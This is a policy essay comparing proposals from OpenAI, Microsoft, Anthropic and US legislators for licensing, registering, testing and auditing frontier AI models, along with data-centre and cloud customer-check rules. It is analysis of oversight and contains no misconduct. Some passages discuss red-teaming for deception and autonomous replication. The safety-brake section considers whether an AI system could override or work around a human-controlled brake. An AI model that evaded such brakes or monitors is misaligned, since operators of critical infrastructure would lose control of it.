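Waiting for a licence to train could be expensive. At the rental price assumed earlier, $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips would cost $480,000 a day. A 90-day wait would cost about $43 million, nearly a third as much as the 289-day training run. A developer could avoid some of this cost by applying early or using the chips for other work, but it would still lose time to its competitors. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman first cited the risk that it would slow American companies and let China or somebody else get ahead.

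A licence to release need not add nearly as much delay. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If officials and outside experts had worked alongside the company's testers during those months, a review might have added little or no delay. That is one reason to license models at release, and another is that the regulator then has a model to examine. The main reasons to require a licence to train are the risk of theft and dangers inside the laboratory, which were more speculative in 2023.

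The regulator will also make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of them dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch four of the five but wrongly flag one in ten of the safe models. The regulator will refuse four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and license one dangerous model. About 70 per cent of its refusals will be mistakes, even though the tests seem fairly accurate. If it makes the tests stricter to catch the fifth dangerous model, it will probably refuse more safe ones as well.

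These numbers are invented, but a real regulator would have trouble finding the true ones. Only a few companies could train such models in 2023, so a regulator might see only a handful of applications a year. It would seldom learn whether a model it had refused to license would have done harm.

A regulator can reduce the harm from its mistakes by leaving room to revise its decisions. It can let a developer whose model fails add safeguards and apply again, and it can limit the first release of a model that passes to a small number of people. Marcus suggested that release to a million or ten million users might reveal problems in time to prevent a release to a hundred million. This approach suits faults that show up in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, but not a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because a single user among the first million could be enough to cause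 the harm.

Licensing may also miss dangerous abilities that are added to a model after its developer has finished testing it. In spring 2023 hobbyists were experimenting with Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model make plans and carry them out. It did not work well, but it showed that outsiders could add abilities in this way. Microsoft's proposed monitoring after release would help with this. A licence that OpenAI obtained before training would help only if its conditions continued to apply afterwards.

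Understanding AI advised Congress to wait a year or two and pay for research into the harms in the meantime. It also mentioned the danger that licences would entrench OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Microsoft could answer that their licences were for future models and that Congress would need that time to set up a regulator. That is a fair answer, but it is weakened by how little of the scheme they had worked out.

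### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework's first element was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. The others covered legal liability, national security, transparency and consumer protection.

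AGORA's archived text of the senators' *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* applies the licensing regime to companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", and gives GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI had asked for licences for future models only, but the framework seemed to cover GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling.

Under the senators' framework, companies would have to register with the oversight body if their models were highly capable or had high-risk uses, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could audit companies that applied for licences, according to *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell.

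Writing for Microsoft on September 12 in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework a strong and positive step and supported its licensing regime. He thought most models, which do one job such as translating text, needed no new legislation, but he considered the risks of the most capable ones too important to leave to self-regulation.

Smith repeated the three goals from the May blueprint but was less definite about the conditions. Microsoft had called monitoring after release "essential" in May, but in September Smith said it "may also help". He said a licensing regime "may require" notice of large training runs, and highly capable models "may need" extensive testing. The softer wording could be ordinary tact towards senators who had yet to write their bill, and Smith did not drop any major condition. He also said Congress should consider the effect on open-source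 models, a concern missing from the blueprint's passage on licences.

Under the third goal, Smith wanted a model evaluated as safe in one country to qualify as safe in another. He compared this to the common aviation standards that let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. Mutual recognition would spare developers a separate review in every country, but it could also lead other countries to accept a lenient regulator's mistake.

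CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to define key elements of the scheme before anyone could license AI firms appropriately. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. The AGORA archive still listed the framework as proposed, not enacted, when it collected the text in September 2024.

### What the two companies said later

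OpenAI had changed its position by March 2025, when it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, and for relief from state AI laws. On May 8, Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe into a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and that he wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

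Cruz's question was loaded. A narrow licence for a few models differs from heavy-handed approval for AI in general, and the European Union's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get official permission before releasing them. Altman could have drawn that distinction and defended the licence he had recommended two years earlier, but he did not. By then the models he had worried about existed, and OpenAI itself had released several that were more capable than GPT-4.

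Altman had also warned about China in 2023, when losing ground to it was the first danger he named to Welch, but he still thought licences were worth having. By 2025 the Trump administration had made winning the AI race with China the centre of its AI policy, and a company that wanted its help had little to gain from asking for licences. Smith, who testified beside Altman at the 2025 hearing, concentrated on electricity, research, skilled workers and exports.

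In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was again discussing limits on the most capable models. His "common limits" on pretraining loss would be an agreement among developers about when to hold back, whereas a government licence would let an official refuse permission even to a developer that had not joined such an agreement. In November 2026 Amodei, whose company had not asked for model licences in 2023, proposed giving the government the power to block risky training.

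## Registration, testing and outside audits

In 2023, Anthropic proposed registration and outside testing instead of model licences. Its answers to several of NTIA's questions together describe a fairly complete procedure.

### From registration to release

Before training the trillion-parameter model from the previous section, the developer would enter the run in a confidential registry held by its national government. Anthropic suggested the entry could give the model's size and type, the total compute, the expected completion date, a safety plan and risk assessment, the procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the people responsible. The law would have to keep the entries secret, and the government would have to guard the registry against spies, because a list of every large training run in the country would be useful to a rival. Anthropic left open which agency should hold the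 registry.

Anthropic wrote "Require pre-registration" in its filing and "Establish pre-registration" in its announcement the same week. The difference in wording may not matter, since the proposed registry is otherwise the same in both.

Evaluators test the model at checkpoints during training, directly after training, and again before deployment. They look for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people or acting autonomously. Outside experts then red-team the model. These experts either work at a central body such as NIST or are independent researchers with access to the model over the internet. The developer cannot release an advanced model until this red-teaming is done.

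The next step depends on whether the model exceeds a risk threshold. No such threshold existed yet, and Anthropic wanted the government to fund research to develop one. If the model is below the threshold, the developer confirms that it meets existing safety standards and deploys it. If the model is above the threshold and its safeguards are inadequate, deployment halts and regulators are notified immediately. They review the case, and the model stays unreleased until proper safeguards are determined.

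A developer can apparently release a model above the threshold if its safeguards are good enough. For example, if red teamers found that the model gave a novice real help with a pathogen, the developer might add a filter, ask them to try again, and release the model if the filter worked.

### How far the halt differs from a licence

Unlike a licence, Anthropic's scheme lets a developer with satisfactory test results release its model without waiting to hear from the regulator. A small agency could therefore concentrate on the few models that did badly, and a backlog would not delay the rest.

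Registration and testing differ less from licensing once outside red teaming is compulsory. If the only qualified testers are busy for four months, the developer has to wait, just as it might have waited for an official to grant a licence. If NIST does the red teaming itself, the government controls the timing. Once a model is halted, its developer needs something close to a licence to deploy it.

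Anthropic also did not say who decides that a model has exceeded the threshold or that its safeguards are too weak, which is probably the largest gap in the scheme. Regulators hear about the problem afterwards, so the first judgment presumably belongs to the developer or the auditor. A developer that has just spent over $100 million on training has a strong reason to judge its own safeguards adequate. If the auditor decides, it has nearly a veto over release, and the law would need to specify how auditors are chosen and who can overrule them.

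The contrast with OpenAI and Microsoft is clearer for training, which the government could not forbid however worrying the entry in the registry.

### What auditors need to see

Anthropic thought an auditor with ordinary customer access would learn too little. If a chatbot refuses to tell the auditor how to make a toxin, either the model lacks the information or its developer has trained it to decline. The auditor can find out which by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, in this case on a small set of examples of answering such questions. If it then gives correct instructions, the information was already in the model. Fine-tuning also shows what a malicious customer could do by customising the model.

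An auditor with a copy of the weights could fine-tune the model freely, but the weights could also be stolen from the auditor's computers. Anthropic said it could not keep its weights secure if outside companies were regularly accessing them. It proposed a fine-tuning interface instead. The auditor sends in training examples, the developer's servers do the training, and the auditor tests the result without seeing the weights. Anthropic was building such an interface for the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had tested Claude and GPT-4.

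This is a sensible compromise, but the developer still runs the servers, so the auditor has to trust that it is testing the model customers will get. Anthropic also expected that future auditors might need access to the weights themselves, especially if researchers learned to examine a model's inner workings directly. It suggested that companies and auditors exchange staff, noting that leading auditors in other industries sometimes place employees inside the companies they monitor.

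### Too few tests and too few testers

Anthropic asked that the red-teaming mandate wait until good outside options existed, because almost everyone who could do the work was employed by AI companies. A red teamer needs knowledge of a field such as virology and skill at drawing worrying behaviour out of a model, which was rare. Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center since November 2022 to test whether its model could copy itself and acquire resources. It reported that auditors still relied heavily on the companies' own staff.

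Tests were scarce too. Anthropic gave the example of BBQ, a set of questions that measures social bias. Seven doctoral students and a professor built it over six months, about two and a half person-years of work, and developers still had to write their own software to run it. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would probably take longer, since it needs specialists and some secrecy.

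The shortage of outside testers was real, but it also suited the companies that employed nearly all the testers. Anthropic didn't say when the mandate should begin or how to judge whether there were enough outsiders. It also warned policymakers against "static standards" and said that, at least in the near term, they should treat the search for hidden abilities as joint research between auditors and companies "rather than a compliance exercise". That is reasonable advice for a young science, but it is hard to combine with a test that a developer must complete before release.

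There were still too few auditors in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* said its plan depended partly on rapid growth in their number. The paper proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what an audit can and cannot establish. The first level would be the baseline for highly capable models, and the second would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Checking that developers register

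A developer could also not register. Anthropic listed ways to catch this, but only as things the government "could also explore". One was a registry of who holds the most advanced AI chips and what they use them for. An inspector could then question a company that had run 10,000 such chips for months without registering a training run. Other suggestions were remote or on-site monitoring, action against developers that broke the rules, and tracking exports of the weights and code of models above a capability threshold.

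The list also includes "safety verification" of large new training runs. If developers needed an official to verify their safety plan before starting a run, registration would amount to licensing. Anthropic did not discuss this possibility, and admitted it did not know how to make such a system robust without invading privacy or burdening American companies.

### Outside and inside assessors

OpenAI was also open to registration, so that policymakers could see what was coming, but it did not list what a developer would disclose.

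OpenAI mostly asked questions about outside assessment: who should choose the assessors, how to be sure of their expertise and incentives, what standard they should apply, and how an assessment should allow for a system that changes afterwards. For its own testing, OpenAI recruited academics and industry professionals and gave them early access to systems still in development. Such testers can find many problems, but they may hesitate to offend the company because it decides whether to invite them back.

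Google proposed risk assessments by "independent internal or external experts", which would have let companies assess their own systems. An internal expert knows the system well, can examine it with less risk of leaks, and can be appointed immediately, but works for the same company as the people who want to launch the product. Google wanted penalties for companies that broke the rules, after a reasonable chance to fix the problem. It also proposed a Global Forum on AI to agree on consistent methods of red teaming.

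Microsoft had internal red teams but did not think they were enough, since the licence conditions it proposed also required testing by outsiders. The results would have gone to a regulator that had to approve every release, so an official might still have questioned a weak test. Under Anthropic's scheme, a model could be released after a weak test without a regulator's approval, so the quality of the auditors matters more.

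### Amodei before the Senate

Dario Amodei took a firmer position when he testified on July 25, 2023. He began with the speed of progress, estimating in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these trends amount to a roughly six- to twentyfold increase a year. He therefore urged senators to make policy for the AI that would exist in two or three years.

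His main worry over that period was biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the bioweapon-making steps that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. The forecast was an extrapolation, and he offered to brief senators on the details only in private, so the public could not check it.

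Amodei wanted to require new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests", both during development and before release. In his opening statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said that third parties and the government's own national security experts should conduct some of the tests. The tests would put national security dangers first but could also cover bias, privacy and copyright. He suggested that NIST oversee them. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

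This went beyond Anthropic's June filing, which had proposed halting a model that exceeded a risk threshold without adequate safeguards. Amodei now wanted Congress to require all models to pass tests before deployment. His prepared statement did not mention licences, but requiring a model to pass official tests before release is much like requiring a licence. On the same panel, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal explicitly asked for licences, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley supported both licensing and third-party testing.

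Amodei also told senators that the science of testing was "in its infancy" and that it was hard to find everything a model might do wrong before deploying it widely, so he wanted the government to fund research on measurement. Anthropic had said in its filing that outside testers should be available before the mandate began, but Amodei did not say which should come first. A senator drafting a bill from his testimony could easily have written a requirement that nobody was ready to carry out.

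### What became binding

On July 21, four days before the hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external security testing before release, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) reports that the red-teaming commitment covers misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats.

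Google and Meta had not asked for outside testing to be compulsory, but both promised to do it voluntarily. The promise was easy to make because it demanded little. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* notes that the commitments were non-binding and applied only to generative models more powerful than the best then available. The companies did not agree on a pass mark or promise to hold back a model that did badly in testing. At Amodei's hearing, Senator Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the think tank CNAS, its own Paul Scharre described them as a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

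Part of the scheme became binding that October, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training models above the compute threshold to report to the federal government. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in remarks published on openparliament.ca, that developers had to report the results of their audits and evaluations, including those on designing biological weapons. This resembled Anthropic's registry with some test results added. But the order did not require developers to pass the tests, so a company could have reported an alarming result and released the model anyway. A president could also revoke the order without Congress, and Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

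California then made part of the scheme law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of highly capable models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns.

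SB 53 requires developers to disclose their evaluations, as Anthropic had asked in 2023, but it does not require advance registration or red teaming by outsiders. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, and it can release a model without the state's approval. The law's effect depends partly on how California applies it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect those choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

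### Anthropic's draft bill

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington for less than he had in 2023. He opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and called for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The standard would have required companies to disclose more about their testing, which is a weaker requirement than having to pass a test.

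In June 2026, alongside a new Anthropic policy framework, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei again called for compulsory testing, this time for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. He also said the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's framework of the same month would also have required a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block deployment, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such a requirement would be only as strong as the evaluating agency's staffing.

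On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that a federal judge, not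 an agency, would then decide whether to halt the model.

The word "imminent" makes the government's power under Anthropic's draft much narrower than under the 2023 filing. Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning to use it that way. Inadequate safeguards would be enough to stop the release under the 2023 filing, but under the draft the government would have to convince a judge that harm was close, which it might be unable to do until an attack was under way. SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the risks that developers must assess and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act.

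Critics objected at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, with four cosponsors from both parties, to oversee highly capable models. He thought the draft arguably made it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. That is plausible, because the draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed a model to be blocked only on the grounds it listed.

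Anthropic's replies were not entirely consistent. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework the company had advocated since June and contained "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then said the bill translated those ideas into legislative language, at policymakers' request, and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill shows Congress what it is asking for, and so what it would settle for. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes, saying he had not read the text and his team had gone beyond its task, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic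 CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports.

### Amodei's November proposals

By then Amodei (2026) had outlined much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. It was based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development.

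Parekh (2026), in *AI*, proposes that developers be required to assess a model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security dangers. The government could block its release or stop a training run, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Evaluators embedded in the companies would work like bank examiners, with access similar to an employee's. This arrangement develops Anthropic's 2023 remark about auditors who sit inside the companies they monitor.

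Amodei preferred to control the pace with capability thresholds rather than a cap on the compute used for research. An agency would stop models that crossed a threshold without matching safety and security, so a developer could continue by improving its safeguards. Parekh rightly called the combination "something close to a license to train". Anthropic had not asked for such a power in 2023.

| Anthropic's proposal | Who tests | What stops a model | Who decides |
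|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA comment, June 2023 | Outside red teamers, at NIST or elsewhere | Exceeding a risk threshold without adequate safeguards | Not specified; regulators review after a halt |
| Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | Third parties and government experts, among others | Failing safety tests before release | Not specified; NIST oversees testing |
| Draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge |
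| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed testers | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards, during training or at release | A government agency |

The new proposal was a speed limit: after training a model that advances the state of the art, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself, as an experiment. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The gap between 14 and 60 days illustrates Amodei's argument for a law, which is that a company thinks it can give up only so much while its competitors remain free to continue.

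He also wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That is hard to reconcile with the October draft, which would have overridden some state laws.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. They may do better in the new Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders want AI legislation, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. However, President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

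## Safety brakes, licensed data centres and customer checks

Licences, registration and outside testing apply to the company that develops a model. In its May 2023 blueprint, Microsoft also proposed rules for organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure and for the data centres that supply the computing power.

### Brakes for critical infrastructure

Microsoft took the idea of a safety brake from lifts. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own lift in front of a New York crowd, and the brake caught the car. Microsoft wanted something similar for AI that controls power grids, water systems, emergency responses or city traffic, and proposed four steps:

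1. The government defines which AI systems need a brake.
2. Developers build the brake into the system, so that it can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or shut down.
3. Operators test the system in the setting where they will use it, and keep monitoring it, to make sure that people stay in control.
4. The system runs only in a licensed data centre, whose operator has a separate means of intervening.

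The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and communications, but much of the AI in those sectors is low-risk. Microsoft therefore suggested four criteria for identifying systems that need a brake. It joined them with "and", so a system would presumably have to meet all four. The table applies the criteria to two tools at an imaginary electricity company.

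| Mark of a covered system | AI that balances the grid | AI that answers billing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Its decisions affect a large networked system | Yes, the regional grid | No, one customer at a time |
| It processes or directs physical inputs and outputs | Yes, meters, power plants and batteries | No, only text |
| It operates autonomously or semi-autonomously | Yes | Yes |
| It could cause large-scale harm | Yes, a blackout | No, a wrong bill |

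A grid operator has to match supply to demand from second to second. In the United States, the current alternates at about 60 cycles per second when the two are in balance, and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose the AI system reads the frequency, forecasts demand, and tells power plants and batteries how much power to supply. One hot evening, a faulty sensor falsely indicates a surplus, and the system orders the plants to cut output while demand is still rising.

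The company's own brake is the first layer of protection. A separate program detects that the AI is cutting output while the frequency falls, disconnects the AI, and hands control to conventional software and a human dispatcher. If this brake fails too, perhaps because it relies on the same faulty sensor, the data centre is the second layer. Its staff cut the link between the AI and the power plants, probably after an urgent call from the dispatcher.

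The comparison with lifts is slightly too reassuring, because a stopped lift is safe but a grid still needs balancing after the AI stops. Microsoft did not specify what would take over. The brake works only if the grid company keeps a backup system and people who know how to use it, which may be hard to justify after several years without trouble.

The second layer could itself cause a blackout, because data-centre staff will know much less about the grid than the dispatcher does and might disconnect a system that was working properly. Microsoft expected the operator, the data centre and regulators to coordinate closely, but did not settle who would have the authority to apply the brake.

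The billing tool would be exempt, and Microsoft gave customer service agents as an example of low-risk AI. But the exemption depends on what the tool can control. If the company later let it disconnect customers through their smart meters, one error could cut off thousands of homes. The tool would then have all four marks even though nobody had changed the model, so a regulator would need to know when a tool is given new controls.

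### Whether a system could get round its brake

Microsoft acknowledged the objection that an AI system more capable than people might override its safety brake, or predict people's responses and work around them. In reply, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, which had found GPT-4 and Claude incapable of evading human oversight. Microsoft accepted that testing had to continue, and argued that this risk was a reason to license the most capable models.

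Those tests were a reasonable answer in May 2023, but they covered only two models and are no guide to the models of 2026. METR's results on long software tasks suggest that today's models are far more capable, and one of them might well find a weakness in a badly designed brake. An electricity company would need new tests of the model it planned to use, in the setting where it would run.

Keeping the brake out of the AI's reach would also help. A simple electrical relay that disconnects the AI whenever the frequency leaves a fixed range works without the AI's cooperation, and if no network connects the two, the AI's software skills are of little use against it. Microsoft's second layer relies on the same principle, if the data centre's controls are truly separate.

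Microsoft wanted it to be "provable" that people could remain in control at all times. Engineers can perhaps prove that a relay will open at a certain frequency, but it protects only against failures its designers anticipated. For example, an AI system could hold the frequency steady all afternoon by draining every battery, and the relay would not open until the evening peak, when the batteries were already empty.

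Safety brakes do not help against the misuse of a general-purpose model. If a criminal asks a chatbot to help break into an electricity company's network, the chatbot has no brake because it does not control any infrastructure, and the AI that balances the grid, which would have one, may not be involved. Microsoft proposed to address misuse through the licence for highly capable models and the customer checks described below.

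### What a licensed data centre would have to do

Microsoft wanted the government to license the data centres used for highly capable models, as well as those running critical infrastructure. It called the data centres an "effective control point" because nobody could build a highly capable model without huge amounts of computing power and specialised chips.

To get a licence, an operator would have to satisfy the regulator about its cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, including the means to apply a brake. It might also have to show that it complied with export controls. The security conditions matter because a model can fit on a portable drive. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take up about two terabytes.

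Once licensed, the operator would have to share information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and in some cases check who was using the models it hosted. Microsoft also suggested, as "one possible approach", that operators report any substantial use of computing that looked like a large training run, so the regulator could investigate whether the customer had a licence to train.

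A customer using 10,000 chips for 289 days would be hard to miss, but the same customer could train for 72 days at each of four data centres, copying the unfinished model from one to the next. Each operator would see about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of Anthropic's suggested threshold. To catch this, the regulator would have to collect reports on much smaller runs and add them together. Many of those reports would concern harmless work, such as a weather simulation or a busy chatbot.

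Reporting would also be weaker when the developer owned the data centre, as Google did, because the company would be reporting on itself. The regulator would then depend on inspections or records of who had bought the chips.

### Know your cloud, customer and content

Microsoft called its wider scheme KY3C, after the "know your customer" (KYC) rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A bank verifies a new client's identity, works out how risky the client is, and monitors transactions for anything suspicious, such as a small bakery suddenly receiving millions of dollars from abroad.

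Under "know your cloud", the developer of a powerful model would have to make sure that the data centre it used had a licence.

"Know your customer" checks would apply in sensitive cases, and would be the duty of whichever company dealt with the customer directly, whether that was the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator. Microsoft admitted that it had not worked out who should collect and keep the data. This is harder than in banking, where one institution usually knows both who the client is and what they do with their money. Suppose a laboratory subscribes to a chemistry assistant that a start-up has built on another company's model. The start-up knows who the laboratory is, the model's developer may see the questions, and the cloud operator may see little more than how much computing is used. To recognise a dangerous customer, they might have to pool what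 they know, which would reduce the laboratory's privacy. Even then, they would know little about the customer's intentions, since a malicious chemist may have excellent credentials.

Microsoft's "know your content" duty would require labels in important situations so that the public would know when AI had produced a video or audio recording, or altered an original. Microsoft planned to attach a signed record of origin to images from two of its own products. Viewers can check such a record, but a missing label proves very little, because a screenshot may not preserve the record and people who make fakes to deceive have no reason to add one.

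Smith, Microsoft's president, took these ideas to Brussels in June 2023. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, he acknowledged that the European Union's draft AI Act did not expressly require customer checks, but thought they would be key to complying with it. He also wanted the G7 group of large democracies to put safety brakes, model licences and duties for data centres into a voluntary code, which each country would then build into its own system.

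### Who would gain from data-centre licences

As one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, Microsoft had an obvious interest here. GeekWire, reporting on the blueprint's launch, observed that licensing could shield established companies from competition. Few rivals could match the nearly 350 people Microsoft had working on AI governance.

Microsoft had anticipated some of this. It wrote that a licence holder did not have to be a giant cloud provider. An infrastructure operator could build its own facility and qualify, it said, and developers could do the same or choose among several licensed vendors.

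These assurances would prevent a formal monopoly, but a small operator would still be at a disadvantage because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a licence cost $5 million a year to maintain, that would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a cloud company with sales of $10 billion, and 10 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. Ordinary web hosts would not need a licence, since the scheme covered only highly capable models and designated infrastructure. The electricity company may have good reasons to keep its control software in its own building, but it would have to meet the licensing standards for one small facility, and might decide to rent from Microsoft instead.

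### The customer-identification rule

The government had considered customer checks for cloud companies before Microsoft published its blueprint. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose them because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, these servers appeal to hackers because they come with a domestic internet address and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

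The result was *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. It would have required cloud providers to collect every new customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and to record the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and, for a company, of any foreign individual who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent of it. A provider that could not do so would have followed a plan written in advance, which might have meant refusing the account or watching it more closely. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks.

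The provider must also tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

This was much narrower than Microsoft's scheme. A provider did not need a licence, and an American company could have rented 10,000 chips without the provider verifying its identity or reporting the run. The distinction between foreign and American customers is also hard to apply, because a provider has to decide who is foreign before it has verified anyone. The Bureau itself asked whether the information it wanted providers to collect would be enough. A hacker with a stolen American name and payment card might pass, and some commenters on an earlier notice had warned that skilled attackers would avoid the checks.

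Cloud companies opposed the rule. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, argued that its scope was incoherent and its standards for an acceptable programme were insufficient. The first complaint has some force, since the proposal covered free trials and services that speed up the delivery of web pages. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the government's goal but predicted that the measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Georgetown centre CSET, supported identity checks but advised the Bureau to delay monitoring AI training until allies had adopted similar rules. That seems wise, because a foreign developer who wanted to avoid the reports could otherwise rent computing power in another country.

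The rule does not appear to have become final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in a summary based on a March 2025 copy. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order on which the AI reports depended, but the identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Washington returned to the subject in 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. In June, Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced a bill on cloud access to AI chips. Gottheimer's office said in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to America's adversaries. Existing law generally prohibits the companies from giving customers' records to the government.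 Moolenaar went further in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), saying the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities. The restriction on sharing records also matters for Microsoft's 2023 idea, because a data centre could not safely report suspicious training runs without clear permission from Congress.

The Commerce Department acted first. Since 2009 it had held that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore use restricted chips in a third country without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this exception. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that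 provides significant computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

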